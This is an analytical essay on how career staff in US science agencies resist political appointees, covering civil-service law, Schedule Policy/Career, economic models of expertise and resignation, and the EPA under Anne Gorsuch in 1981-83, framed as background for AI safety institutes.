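# Staff resistance in government science agencies and what it predicts for AI safety institutes

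## How science agencies are staffed and how staff can resist

Staff resistance is any deliberate act by government employees to stop, change, delay or expose a decision of their own leadership. In US government science agencies, it usually sets career staff, who are hired on merit and stay when administrations change, against political appointees, who are chosen by the president or a department head and normally leave with the administration. Resistance ranges from writing a memo for the file to resigning publicly, and much of it is lawful. Defenders say it stops officials from distorting scientific findings to suit a policy. Critics say that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that an employee who obstructs a lawful instruction overrides those voters. The dispute also matters for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their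 risks, because their specialists work under appointed leaders too.

Staff can delay or expose different things depending on what their agency produces. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes pollution rules and enforces them against companies. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues weather forecasts and keeps records of the oceans and climate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary, and the Commerce Department set up its AI testing center there in 2023. A NOAA forecast reaches the public within hours and can soon be checked against the actual weather. An enforcement case that nobody opens leaves little record, so it is hard to prove that EPA staff are working slowly, even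 when people suspect it.

### Who works there, and how hard they are to remove

Appointees are a small group at the top. The president and department heads appoint about 4,000 people across the whole government and can dismiss most of them at any time.

Below them is the Senior Executive Service, the managers who run offices and laboratories. Most are career staff. An agency may remove a career senior executive only for misconduct, neglect of duty, malfeasance or failure to accept a directed reassignment (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). The last ground is broad, because an appointee who has no other cause to dismiss a laboratory director can order her to a post across the country and dismiss her if she declines.

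Most career scientists are neither appointees nor senior executives. To remove one, an agency must normally give notice and cite misconduct or poor performance, and the employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal personnel disputes. Probationary employees, usually in their first year or two, have few of these rights. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, directed agencies to fire thousands of them. A federal judge found that OPM had exceeded its powers but did not order the agencies to take anyone back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed, and the union AFGE's list of lawsuits shows that an appeals court heard the case in August 2026. Fixed-term hires, such as university scientists on loan,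 are even easier to let go, because an agency needs no reason to let their appointments lapse. A new unit has many people in these weaker positions because everyone there arrived recently.

Job protection for the rest goes back to the Pendleton Act of 1883. Before it, the party that won an election gave government jobs to its supporters. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) argues that protection shields capable people from partisan dismissal and encourages them to build expertise, but also gives elected officials less control over employees who pursue their own policies. In the paper's mathematical model, an employee from the other party who expects to be fired regardless of results has no reason to work hard. The more such employees an administration inherits, the better protection compares with firing at will. The model leaves out public-service motivation, which matters here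 because a scientist who cares about the work may do it well under either rule.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

The usual terms for describing staff resistance come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though shippers could switch to trucks. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service left first, so they were no longer there to complain. Members of a declining organization can likewise leave (exit) or stay and object (voice), and formal models of quitting also start from this choice. Hirschman argued that loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people less likely to leave and so more likely to object, though their objections carry more weight if they might really leave.

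In the early 1980s, while studying unhappy couples, the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues added neglect, which means staying but letting things get worse. Researchers soon applied the idea to workplaces. They also began to treat loyalty as a response in its own right, defined as waiting quietly for things to improve.

Voice takes many forms. Roughly from the least open to the most, and with public resignation, where voice and exit meet, at the end:

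- An internal memo or signed review. Before the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, its statistical reviewers put on file that the trials had not shown convincingly that it worked.
- A formal appeal inside the agency. In 2016 the FDA official Ellis Unger appealed to the commissioner against his superior's decision to approve eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy.
- A complaint to an outside watchdog. Rick Bright, who had led the government's office for developing vaccines and treatments against epidemics, filed one in May 2020 over his removal.
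- A leak. EPA staff passed budget plans to outsiders in the early 1980s.
- Testimony to Congress. The FDA's David Graham told a Senate committee in 2004 that the agency had failed to protect the public from the painkiller Vioxx.
- An open letter. EPA employees published a "Declaration of Dissent" on June 30, 2025.
- A public resignation. Susan Wood left the FDA in 2005 over its delay in allowing sales of emergency contraception without a prescription.

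A leak is hard to place on the scale because it makes the matter public but hides the person responsible. Neglect and quiet exit don't fit on the scale at all. An enforcement lawyer who leaves a file untouched for three months doesn't announce it as resistance, and neither does a toxicologist who takes a university job and cites family reasons. Anyone counting acts of resistance will therefore find the letters but miss most of the neglected files.

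### What the law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids reprisals against most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress made clear that this includes disclosures about the censorship of research if the censorship is one of those wrongs or would cause one. The Office of Special Counsel, an agency separate from the employer, investigates complaints of reprisal. But the act does not generally cover disagreement with a lawful policy decision, and many scientific disputes are similar to such disagreements. A toxicologist who thinks a pollution limit is too lax has a claim only if she can reasonably describe the limit as a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

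Constitutional free speech follows different rules, and a letter from 17 senators to the EPA's administrator (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2025) sets out the main cases from the employees' side. *Pickering* (1968) established that public employees may speak on matters of public concern. *Connick* (1983) denied the same protection to grievances about one's own office. Under *Lane* (2014), speech is official if speaking in that way is ordinarily part of the employee's duties, not just because it draws on knowledge from the job. The senators applied this to the "Declaration of Dissent", whose signers said they wrote on their own time and without agency resources. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, objected that they had signed as agency employees with their work titles. The EPA put more than 140 signers on leave and later dismissed some of them.

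The senators' account leaves out two limits. Courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient office, so speaking on a matter of public concern is not enough to win the case. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court also held that the First Amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties. A reviewer's memo to her supervisor, the most discreet form of voice, therefore has less constitutional protection than a letter she signs on her own time. To protect the memo, she has to rely on whistleblower law or her agency's own rules.

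Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, can investigate officials and publish their findings, but they cannot make an agency act on them. The president can remove inspectors general, though the law requires him to give Congress notice and reasons first. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice, including those for the EPA and the health department, which the FDA is part of.

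### The science order of May 2025

Scientific integrity policies are an agency's own rules against altering or suppressing findings for political reasons, so the agency can also withdraw them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research, rescinded its policy, citing the policy's commitment to diversity and inclusion, according to Scientific American's *Trump Administration Cancels NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*. The EPA issued a new policy four days before Trump's second inauguration. It had scrapped that policy by August 2025, Bravender and Reilly (2025) reported in *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy*.

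Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on May 23, 2025, between the older rules and those two withdrawals. It opens with the argument that agency science was already political. It cites school-reopening guidance that incorporated edits from a teachers' union, and a fisheries opinion based on a worst-case projection for right whales that the agency itself thought was very likely wrong. An appeals court had already overturned the whale opinion, so at least that complaint had support from outside the administration. The order then lists nine marks of good science that few scientists would dispute, including reproducibility, candor about uncertainty and unbiased peer review.

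The dispute is over who enforces the order. Each agency head must name a "senior appointee", meaning a presidential appointee, someone standing in for one, or a non-career senior executive. That person runs the only process for judging alleged violations, unless the law requires another, and may refer some violations to personnel officials for discipline. Until agencies write new integrity policies, they must follow those in force on January 19, 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended. The new policies should "provide for consideration of different or dissenting viewpoints", but the order creates no right that an employee could enforce in court.

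David Michaels, a public health professor, warned in E&E News' *Trump's science guidelines could amplify climate skeptics* that the order gives appointees the final say over how to interpret studies, and that scientists will fear dismissal for an interpretation their boss dislikes. The American Institute of Physics quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, defending the arrangement on the grounds that people appointed to represent the public should help direct research that taxpayers fund. The Union of Concerned Scientists goes further than Michaels in *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed*, warning that appointees can now relabel inconvenient research as "misconduct". The order's wording only partly supports that warning. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and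 differences of opinion. But the appointee's authority covers every rule in the order, including one against relying on "overly precautionary assumptions" in most decisions, and competent scientists often disagree about which assumptions are overly precautionary.

The same group counts nine agencies and departments that plan to rescind or change their integrity policies. At the EPA, internal memos from spring 2026 set out how the agency will approve and publish new research. *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers* (Bogardus and Borst, 2026) describes this as a tightening grip. The agency must also report every year on how it carries out the order, and its first such report is dated January 2026 (EPA, 2026).

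### Appeals against dismissal

Most of these protections matter only if someone independent can reverse a dismissal. Congress gave that job to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members serve staggered seven-year terms. Presidents could once remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026 that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies for any reason or none, so board members no longer have that protection.

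The board was already struggling to decide cases before that. An employee's case goes first to an administrative judge, then to the board, and then to a federal appeals court. From March to October 2025 the board had too few members to decide appeals, Lawfare notes. After it regained a quorum, it declined to rule in nearly half of the cases that challenged administrative actions, largely because one of its two members had stepped aside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). OPM has also issued a rule that lets it declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself. AFGE and three other unions sued over the rule in August 2026.

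The administration has also dismissed some officials by invoking Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, instead of the civil service statutes. The board's two members accepted that theory and held that they have no jurisdiction over the removal of anyone the agency can characterize as an "inferior officer", roughly an official with significant legal authority who answers to a superior. Federal trial judges have been less receptive. In July 2026, Baker and colleagues report, one upheld the protections of a senior executive whom the Federal Emergency Management Agency had fired as its chief financial officer. Another ruled in October that such firings violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Wagner reported on December 4 that a third had let an immigration judge's challenge go ahead (2026, *Judge allows challenge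 to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). A full appeals court had agreed in June to consider the question (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*), and the issue will probably reach the Supreme Court. In a science agency, senior executives with legal powers of their own are the most exposed, because a bench scientist who makes no binding decisions is hard to describe as an officer.

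### Schedule Policy/Career

In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a job category for career staff in policy-related posts whom agencies could dismiss at will. Biden revoked it in 2021. Trump restored it on the first day of his second term under the name Schedule Policy/Career. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, and on June 3 Trump signed the order moving employees into it. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) reports that the order covers about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, 97 percent of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the standard pay scale. OPM had first estimated 50,000.

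The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these employees lose the right to notice and to an appeal before the board. They also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel. According to OPM (2026), reprisals against whistleblowers are still banned, but the employing agency enforces the ban. Defense One (2026) reported that in practice complaints go to the agency's own general counsel, so a manager who accuses her agency's leaders of suppressing a finding must take the complaint to a lawyer who works for them.

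The health and commerce departments, which together contain the FDA, NIH, NOAA and NIST, are among the five departments with the most reclassified positions. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, found that the list of reclassified positions includes NOAA's chief of staff and two deputy directors for research at NIH. Bednar also found epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list, which does not show what policy work they do. He cautions that a job title on the list does not mean that everyone who holds it has moved.

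The administration argues that the policy is needed for accountability. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for serious underperformance. The figures are evidence of a real management problem, but they measure supervisors' beliefs about dealing with misconduct and poor work, so they are little help in judging how often staff obstruct policy. The January 2025 order addressed obstruction more directly by allowing the removal of employees who fail to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". OPM says the rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination. The union AFGE replies that staff who once reported waste and mismanagement will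 now be afraid to, and McKenzie notes that the order came a few weeks after the administration announced plans to make all federal workers sign nondisclosure agreements.

Several unions and advocacy groups have sued. Much depends on one phrase in the statute, which exempts posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from job protection. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, argues that Congress meant only political appointees. The government reads the phrase broadly enough to cover people who merely work with unpublished drafts of regulations, which would include many scientists at a rule-writing agency like the EPA. The final rule also leaves the reclassifying to the president, whose orders are exempt from the procedural law that binds agencies, and this may make the schedule harder to challenge. The rulings on Article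 II firings do not settle these questions. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because they fit the statute best, and that a win in court would allow it to move many more employees.

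## Theories of when staff resist and when it works

An appointee who takes over a science agency can give orders on her first day, but she may need years to learn how well the staff carry them out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the appointee, or the president who appointed her) hands a task to an agent (the career staff), and the agent knows things about the task that the principal does not. If a toxicologist at the EPA reports that a new pollution limit will take eighteen months to justify, the administrator can't easily tell whether six would be enough. He can order a second opinion, hire his own scientists or send an appointee to every meeting, but all of that takes money and time. So he accepts knowing somewhat less than his staff do, and staff who want to resist can take advantage of that.

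Most research treats this private knowledge as the source of staff power. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, Moe (2006) pointed to another source: government employees vote and organize, so they help choose the officials who supervise them. In *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, Gailmard modeled how staff might use their knowledge advantage. A legislature can pay to investigate a question before it delegates, and it can limit what staff may decide. Staff can still overstep those limits if they accept some penalty, which job protection presumably reduces.

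Federal scientists also have several principals. The president appoints their leaders, while Congress writes the laws they carry out and pays their salaries. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) notes that competing political principals each have some democratic legitimacy. This complicates the charge that resistance defies the voters, because an enforcement lawyer who disobeys her administrator by refusing to drop a case may be obeying the Clean Air Act. Having several principals also lets staff pick whichever one agrees with them.

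Having several overseers does not guarantee close oversight. Gailmard showed in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that when one overseer's audit informs all the others, each may leave the expense to someone else. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress mostly relies on "fire alarms", meaning that it waits for people to complain instead of monitoring the agencies itself. On that view, a leak or a scientist's testimony is one way Congress learns what an agency is doing.

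### Expertise in return for influence

These models mostly assume that staff are experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why anyone would become one. Much of what a good official knows, such as her agency's records and the fine points of its rules, is worth little to other employers. If she spends years learning it and her superiors then fire or ignore her, she has wasted the effort.

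In their model, a legislature employs an official for up to two periods and decides in each how far she may move policy from the legislature's preferred position. The results also depend on conditions that nobody can know without study, and the official can choose to put in the effort to study them. She is either a "zealot", who cares how policy turns out, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature can't tell which. After the first period she can take a better-paid job outside or try to stay, though she may lose her post even if she tries to stay.

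Slackers leave for the money, so they never study. A zealot who has not studied leaves too, because the legislature has no reason to give leeway to someone who knows no more than it does. A zealot who has studied stays if

*G* > *w* − *r*

where *w* is outside pay, *r* is government pay, and *G* is how much better she expects policy to turn out, by her own standards, if she makes it instead of her replacement. The legislature gives a known expert more room. It gains from her knowledge even though she bends policy her way, and that extra room raises *G*. But she will study in the first place only if she expects to be there to use it, so the safer her job, the more effort she is willing to put into learning.

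The model has two possible outcomes. In "politicized competence", the zealots become experts and stay. In a "regime of clerkship", nobody learns much, everyone leaves early and the legislature allows no discretion. Neither includes an expert who has no views of her own and simply does as the legislature wishes. An agency ends up with clerks if jobs are insecure enough, expertise is too hard to acquire, outside pay is far higher, or the staff's aims are too far from the legislature's. The same happens if almost every potential recruit is a zealot, because each can then leave and trust the next one to do the work. Government pay somewhat below the market rate is useful because it drives out the slackers.

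Both sides of the dispute over resistance can use Gailmard and Patty's model. Critics can say that the experts have agendas, and Gailmard and Patty cite research that found senior career officials late in the Reagan administration to be much more liberal than the Congress of the mid-2000s. Defenders can answer that the legislature accepted those agendas in order to get expertise, and that taking away influence or job security will eventually take away the expertise too. The model includes no president or appointee and no open resistance. But one can extend it to an appointee who arrives and stops listening to the staff. She withdraws what they were promised after they have developed their expertise, and the long-serving experts lose the most.

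The theory would be weaker if people with no say over policy acquired just as much agency-specific knowledge, or if staff kept learning after an agency lost its discretion. It covers only knowledge that loses value when its owner leaves the agency. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers will learn their trade anyway because other employers pay for it, and the agency's difficulty is keeping them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the pay and promotion rules that retain committed experts differ greatly between agencies, depending on whether other employers will pay for their staff's expertise.

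### A toy example

In an invented example, a specialist values influence on policy at 10 and gives up 4 in outside pay by staying. She stays if her chance of having influence is above 40%, because the expected value of that influence is then more than 4. If outside pay rises and she now gives up 8, she stays only if the chance is above 80%. An appointee who gives her an even chance of influence therefore keeps her in the first case and loses her in the second, though he has treated her the same way.

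The sum leaves out a good deal, including Hirschman's loyalty. The table adds one omitted item at a time.

| What else she weighs | Threshold for *p* if she gives up 4 | Threshold for *p* if she gives up 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Loyalty worth 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pension rights worth 3 that she would lose by leaving | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A 30 percent chance of blocking a harm she rates at 20 | Stays even at 0 | 0.2 |

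Wanting to block harm is the most important motive for resistance. A specialist with no hope of shaping policy may stay only to block policies she considers harmful. If an appointee shuts her out of decisions to make her leave, he may just give her more reason to obstruct him.

### Quitting in protest

Staying can also make staff feel complicit in a policy they oppose. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) uses Gailmard and Patty's zealots and slackers but adds a president who is in charge of them. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a zealot who leaves still cares how policy turns out, whereas in Cameron and de Figueiredo's, leaving gives her "clean hands", so the policy no longer troubles her even though it goes ahead.

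The president and the official each work on policy proposals, and working harder makes each more likely to produce a usable plan. The president then chooses one of the plans or keeps the status quo. The official either helps carry out his choice or quits, in which case a slacker replaces her. An election follows, and the process repeats once. The official quits if she would lose more by carrying out the policy than she expects to gain by still being there next term.

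Cameron and de Figueiredo place policies on a line with the status quo at 0. Suppose the president wants 0.75 and a more moderate official on the same side wants 0.25. She will probably quit, because the president's plan is 0.5 away from her ideal and the status quo is only 0.25 away. A few officials whose ideal is just short of halfway between the status quo and the president's position stay because they hope to moderate him later, which Cameron and de Figueiredo call "I can make a difference".

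Now suppose a hostile president moves policy to −0.2. An official who wants 0.25 and another who wants 1.5 both lose 0.2, because policy has moved the same distance away from each. But if there is an even chance that the next president will want 0.75, then in the model staying is worth about 0.25 to the more extreme official and almost nothing to the moderate. So the moderate leaves and the extreme official waits. After several changes of party, the agencies keep their most extreme zealots and their slackers.

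Officials who oppose the president also stop drafting new policy while he is in office, because he would reject anything they wanted. The model rules out sabotage, but an appointee or a researcher could easily mistake this slowdown for deliberate neglect.

In this model, the threat of resignations doesn't make a president propose something milder, because he considers only his current term and slackers can carry out his plan once he has it. The resignations hurt a later president of the other party, because the people who would have drafted his policies have gone. Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that presidents gain from making policy in the White House even when agency staff agree with them.

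Resignations can therefore change a decision only if one of the model's assumptions is wrong. There may be nobody else who can do the work, as when an agency loses the few people who can review a certain kind of drug, or a public resignation may alert Congress. Cameron and de Figueiredo briefly consider a president who must keep his policy close enough to what Congress wants that it won't overturn him. Fewer of the officials who oppose him leave because he proposes a milder policy, but he does so because of the votes in Congress rather than to prevent resignations.

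Evidence that policies regularly collapse after the objectors leave, or that their replacements soon prove just as committed, would count against the model. The model assumes that all the zealots in an agency want the same policy, so it compares moderate agencies with extreme ones and explains little about disagreements between two colleagues.

### Reputation and allies

Audiences outside government play little part in either model. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, opens with a case that such an audience decided. Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. In 1903 the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, denounced the idea and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicized the bureau's work and won over scientists, much of the press,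 women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organizations. In 1905 Congress gave him the forests, with the votes of committee members who had applauded Cannon two years before. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that were not mentioned in the law.

Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians defer although they would prefer something else. He argues that autonomy depends on the agency doing something politicians can't get elsewhere and having supporters from different parties, classes and interests. A politician who overrules such an agency has no good substitute for it and angers people who otherwise have little in common. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define the reputation that supports this autonomy as a set of beliefs that many audiences hold about an organization's capacities,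 intentions, history and mission.

The Interior Department had more formal power than Pinchot did. It paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state and had more than $100 million to spend on irrigating the West. But congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organization dictated its pension decisions, and its irrigation service squandered the money. Carpenter also found that hiring on merit did not by itself make agencies independent of parties and interest groups, so job protection may keep experts in their posts without giving them any influence.

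Pinchot's victory is a qualified example of resistance, because he had President Theodore Roosevelt on his side when he beat the Speaker of the House. He later fought with President Taft's Interior secretary, and Taft dismissed him in 1910. The forests stayed with the Agriculture Department, so the reputation protected the program better than it protected Pinchot.

Autonomy can also serve bad ends. The Post Office official Anthony Comstock used it to build what Carpenter describes as the most feared moral police agency the country had known. Yet when Roosevelt and his allies in Congress tried to use that power against their political opponents, postal officials refused. Their refusal came from the same independence that let Comstock police people's mail.

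Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* later traced the FDA's influence to its reputation for competence and vigilance, and argued that this reputation also limits the agency. An FDA known for caution damages that reputation if it approves a doubtful drug, whoever ordered the approval. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, admired the history but found the book less useful on what motivates regulators. That criticism seems fair, because reputation can explain why politicians give way but not why a particular reviewer decides to object.

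Winning a dispute also makes an agency look strong, so it is easy to credit the win to its reputation afterwards. A fair test has to measure the agency's reputation and allies before the dispute starts. Carpenter's theory would look weaker if leaders overruled well-regarded agencies without political damage, or if agencies with a single narrow group of supporters won just as often. He left out the military and the State Department because the president has more constitutional authority over them. Rulings such as *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthen the president's control over domestic agencies too, so Carpenter's cases from 1860 to 1930 may overstate what a good reputation can do now.

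### Predictions to test

The theories disagree most sharply about who leaves. Hirschman expected the people who care most to go first, whereas Cameron and de Figueiredo expect the strongest opponents to stay and the moderates to go. Their model also predicts that departures follow an unwelcome policy, so a wave of resignations before a new president has changed anything would count against it. Personnel records that show when people left and roughly where they stood politically can help settle this. In the toy example, people with well-paid alternatives would also leave after a smaller loss of influence, whatever their politics.

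Resistance should be most common where long-serving staff have specialized knowledge and influence to lose. That describes FDA drug reviewers and EPA rule-writers better than a new office full of recent hires. Resistance should also increase the further the staff's views are from the president's. It is probably more visible to outsiders when staff have supporters in Congress and the press, because those supporters give them a reason to object openly. Staff without them may just stop proposing things. Interviews such as Marissa Golden's with career staff of the Reagan years are more likely to find this kind of resistance than a count of open letters.

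Leaders are unlikely to back down over resignations alone. They are more likely to back down when the agency provides something the public can't get elsewhere, when its defenders include members of the president's own party, and when outsiders can check the staff's claims. The historical record will miss some of the staff's successes, because an appointee who expects to lose may drop a plan before anyone writes it down.

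## The EPA from 1981 to 1983, in the historical record and the enforcement counts

The fight inside the EPA during Ronald Reagan's first term is probably the most cited case of successful staff resistance in American government. Reagan had campaigned against regulatory "overreach", and he chose an administrator who meant to shrink the agency. By the end of 1983, she and more than 20 other appointees had left, and the agency soon began to grow again. Staff helped bring this about, mainly by leaking documents, but it is harder to say how much they helped because a Democratic House, the FBI, the press and the administration's own lawyers also contributed.

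### The cuts

Anne Gorsuch was a 38-year-old telephone company lawyer who had served two terms in the Colorado legislature. *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) says she reportedly became EPA administrator partly because she answered favorably when David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, asked whether the agency could shrink by half. The history is hostile to both Reagan's and Trump's appointees and relies partly on employees' recollections decades later, so congressional and agency records are safer sources for votes and budgets.

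Gorsuch took office on May 20, 1981, and told employees that the agency would do more with less and "with fewer of you". The next month she broke up the Office of Enforcement and spread its lawyers and technical staff across six program offices. Staff called the day "Black Friday", and one of them believed she wanted to neutralize the strongest environmental advocates. According to the history site Bunk, Gorsuch called the old system "bean counting" because the EPA judged itself by how many enforcement actions it took and rules it issued, whatever they achieved. That is a fair objection to any count of enforcement cases, including the later ones.

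Sellers and colleagues put the staff loss under Gorsuch at 26 percent. The EPA's table shows a smaller fall of 17 percent, from 13,078 employees in fiscal year 1980 to 10,832 in 1983. The agency's total budget fell by 21 percent over the same years, but much of the budget went to cities for sewage plants, so the total is a poor guide to what the EPA itself could do. *The Environmental Protection Agency* (Thomasian, Rubin and Hoffman, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, looks instead at the four programs for air, water, hazardous waste and toxic substances, though its figures for 1983 are estimates.

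| | 1981 | 1983 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole EPA workforce | 12,667 | 10,832 | −14% |
| Staff of the four programs | 5,977 | 4,598 | −23% |
| Enforcement staff in those programs | 1,513 | 1,011 | −33% |
| Enforcement money, in 1982 dollars | $82 million | $49 million | −40% |

Congress passed these budgets, so both elected branches approved the cuts. Thomasian and colleagues also gave some ordinary reasons for the fall in water spending: the agency had nearly finished setting its discharge standards, and the administration wanted the states to run more of the program. Few states expected to replace the federal money they were losing.

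Court cases fell faster than the budget. To take a polluter to court, an EPA regional office normally sends the case to headquarters, which refers it to the Justice Department. Sellers and colleagues report that in Gorsuch's first year, the regions sent 79 percent fewer cases to headquarters, and headquarters sent 69 percent fewer to the Justice Department. Most regional employees are career staff, so the 79 percent drop is hard to reconcile with consistent staff resistance. Some may have seen no point in preparing cases that headquarters would drop. The reorganization had also moved many of the lawyers who would have worked on these cases.

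### The leaks

In June 1981 someone gave Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, the administration's draft revision of the Clean Air Act. Industry lobbyists had contributed heavily to the draft, and EPA staff had little say in it. Waxman called it "a blueprint for the destruction of our clean air laws". He chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the act, and the revision stalled.

That September, worried employees took the agency's budget plans to Bill Drayton, a Democratic political appointee who had run planning and budgeting at the EPA under President Carter and could interpret the figures. Drayton persuaded the New York Times to publish the story, which ran on the front page on September 29 under a headline warning that money and staff for environmental protection might be halved. He became the main organizer outside the agency, leading "Save EPA", a group of nearly 600 former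 employees that publicized the cuts and passed leaked documents to congressional investigators.

Inside the EPA, some employees called themselves "the underground" and traded information over beers near headquarters. Others formed a union to defend their jobs and the agency's scientific integrity. A few objected under their own names. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whistle-blower accuses EPA of 'sweetheart deals'* (1983) reports that Hugh Kaufman, an engineer in the hazardous waste program, accused EPA officials of giving polluters "sweetheart deals". He also said that some polluters had gone to the White House to try to stop him, according to the article. William Sanjour, a midlevel manager who also worked on hazardous waste, wrote in CHEJ's *From the Files of a Whistleblower* that Congress asked him to testify on his own views five times over the years.

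Some of these disclosures are easier to defend than others. Kaufman alleged that officials were favoring companies they were supposed to pursue, the sort of wrongdoing whistleblower laws are meant to expose. Critics of staff resistance have a stronger case against leaking the budget plan, which was a lawful proposal the administration was still working on. An employee who leaks such a plan because she dislikes the policy is trying to influence a decision that belongs to elected officials. Her defenders can reply that Congress decides the budget and was going to need the information anyway.

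### Superfund and the contempt vote

The scandal that ended Gorsuch's tenure concerned Superfund, a $1.6 billion program that Congress had created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites and make the companies responsible pay. By the fall of 1982, two House subcommittees, chaired by John Dingell and Elliott Levitas, suspected that big chemical companies were paying less than their share. Leaked documents had helped draw the subcommittees' attention to the program.

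At first the EPA told Levitas's subcommittee that it could see the enforcement files if it kept them confidential. According to Fisher's *Congressional Investigations* (2003), a Congressional Research Service history of such disputes, the administration reversed this position after other committees asked for similar files. On November 30, 1982, Reagan instructed Gorsuch to withhold sensitive documents from open cases, on the grounds that they would reveal the government's legal strategy. She withheld 64 documents. Wyoming Public Media (2022) reported that Reagan's lawyers had been looking for a test case on executive privilege, the president's claimed power to keep information from Congress, and had found one in Superfund.

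The subcommittee voted 9 to 2 to cite Gorsuch for contempt. On December 16 the full House agreed by 259 to 105 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 797*), with 55 Republicans in the majority by Fisher's count. The Justice Department, which had advised Gorsuch to withhold the documents, declined to prosecute her and sued the House instead. A judge dismissed the suit and told the two sides to settle, after which the administration agreed to release the documents in stages. Committee members and up to two of their staff eventually read them without redactions.

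Rita Lavelle ran Superfund after working in public relations for the chemical industry and for Aerojet General. She took part in decisions about waste that a former employer had dumped. Reagan dismissed her in February 1983. She then defied a subpoena, and the House held her in contempt by a vote of 413 to 0. She was the only EPA official involved to be indicted, and in 1984 a court sentenced her to six months in prison, five years' probation and a $10,000 fine for lying to Congress about her management of the program.

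Gorsuch resigned on March 9, 1983, after learning that the Justice Department could no longer defend her before Congress because the FBI was investigating the agency. Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, a Republican who had been the EPA's first administrator and whom both parties respected. Employees later described his return as a rescue, and one compared it to "night turning into day".

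The change lasted. By 1987 the EPA had more employees than in 1980, and by 1988 it had 14,442. *EPA and Congress (1994-2000)* (Cannon 2001) reports that the later administrators under Reagan and George H. W. Bush held views consistently to the left of the president's, partly because the White House wanted to avoid another such fiasco. The staff had gained a leader who believed in the agency's mission, but the president still decided the big policies, and neither Ruckelshaus nor his successor could persuade Reagan to act more forcefully on acid rain.

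### Could the staff have done it alone?

Leaks alone were almost certainly not enough to protect the EPA. They began within weeks of Gorsuch's arrival, and the agency kept losing people and money for the next two years. The Clean Air Act draft is the clearest case of a leak that helped to stop a proposal, and it worked because its recipient chaired the relevant subcommittee. Employees who leaked a document had no power to subpoena the rest of the file or order an FBI investigation.

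Pressure was also growing outside the agency. In March 1982 ten environmental groups published Friends of the Earth's *Indictment* (1982), which included falling enforcement among its charges against Reagan. Cannon cites polls from 1982 and 1983 in which substantial majorities opposed Reagan's environmental policies, and thinks they probably emboldened Gorsuch's critics in Congress. Environmental groups won some court cases against looser pollution rules. Ruckelshaus recalled that even big business pressed the White House to change course, because it preferred stable rules and feared a backlash.

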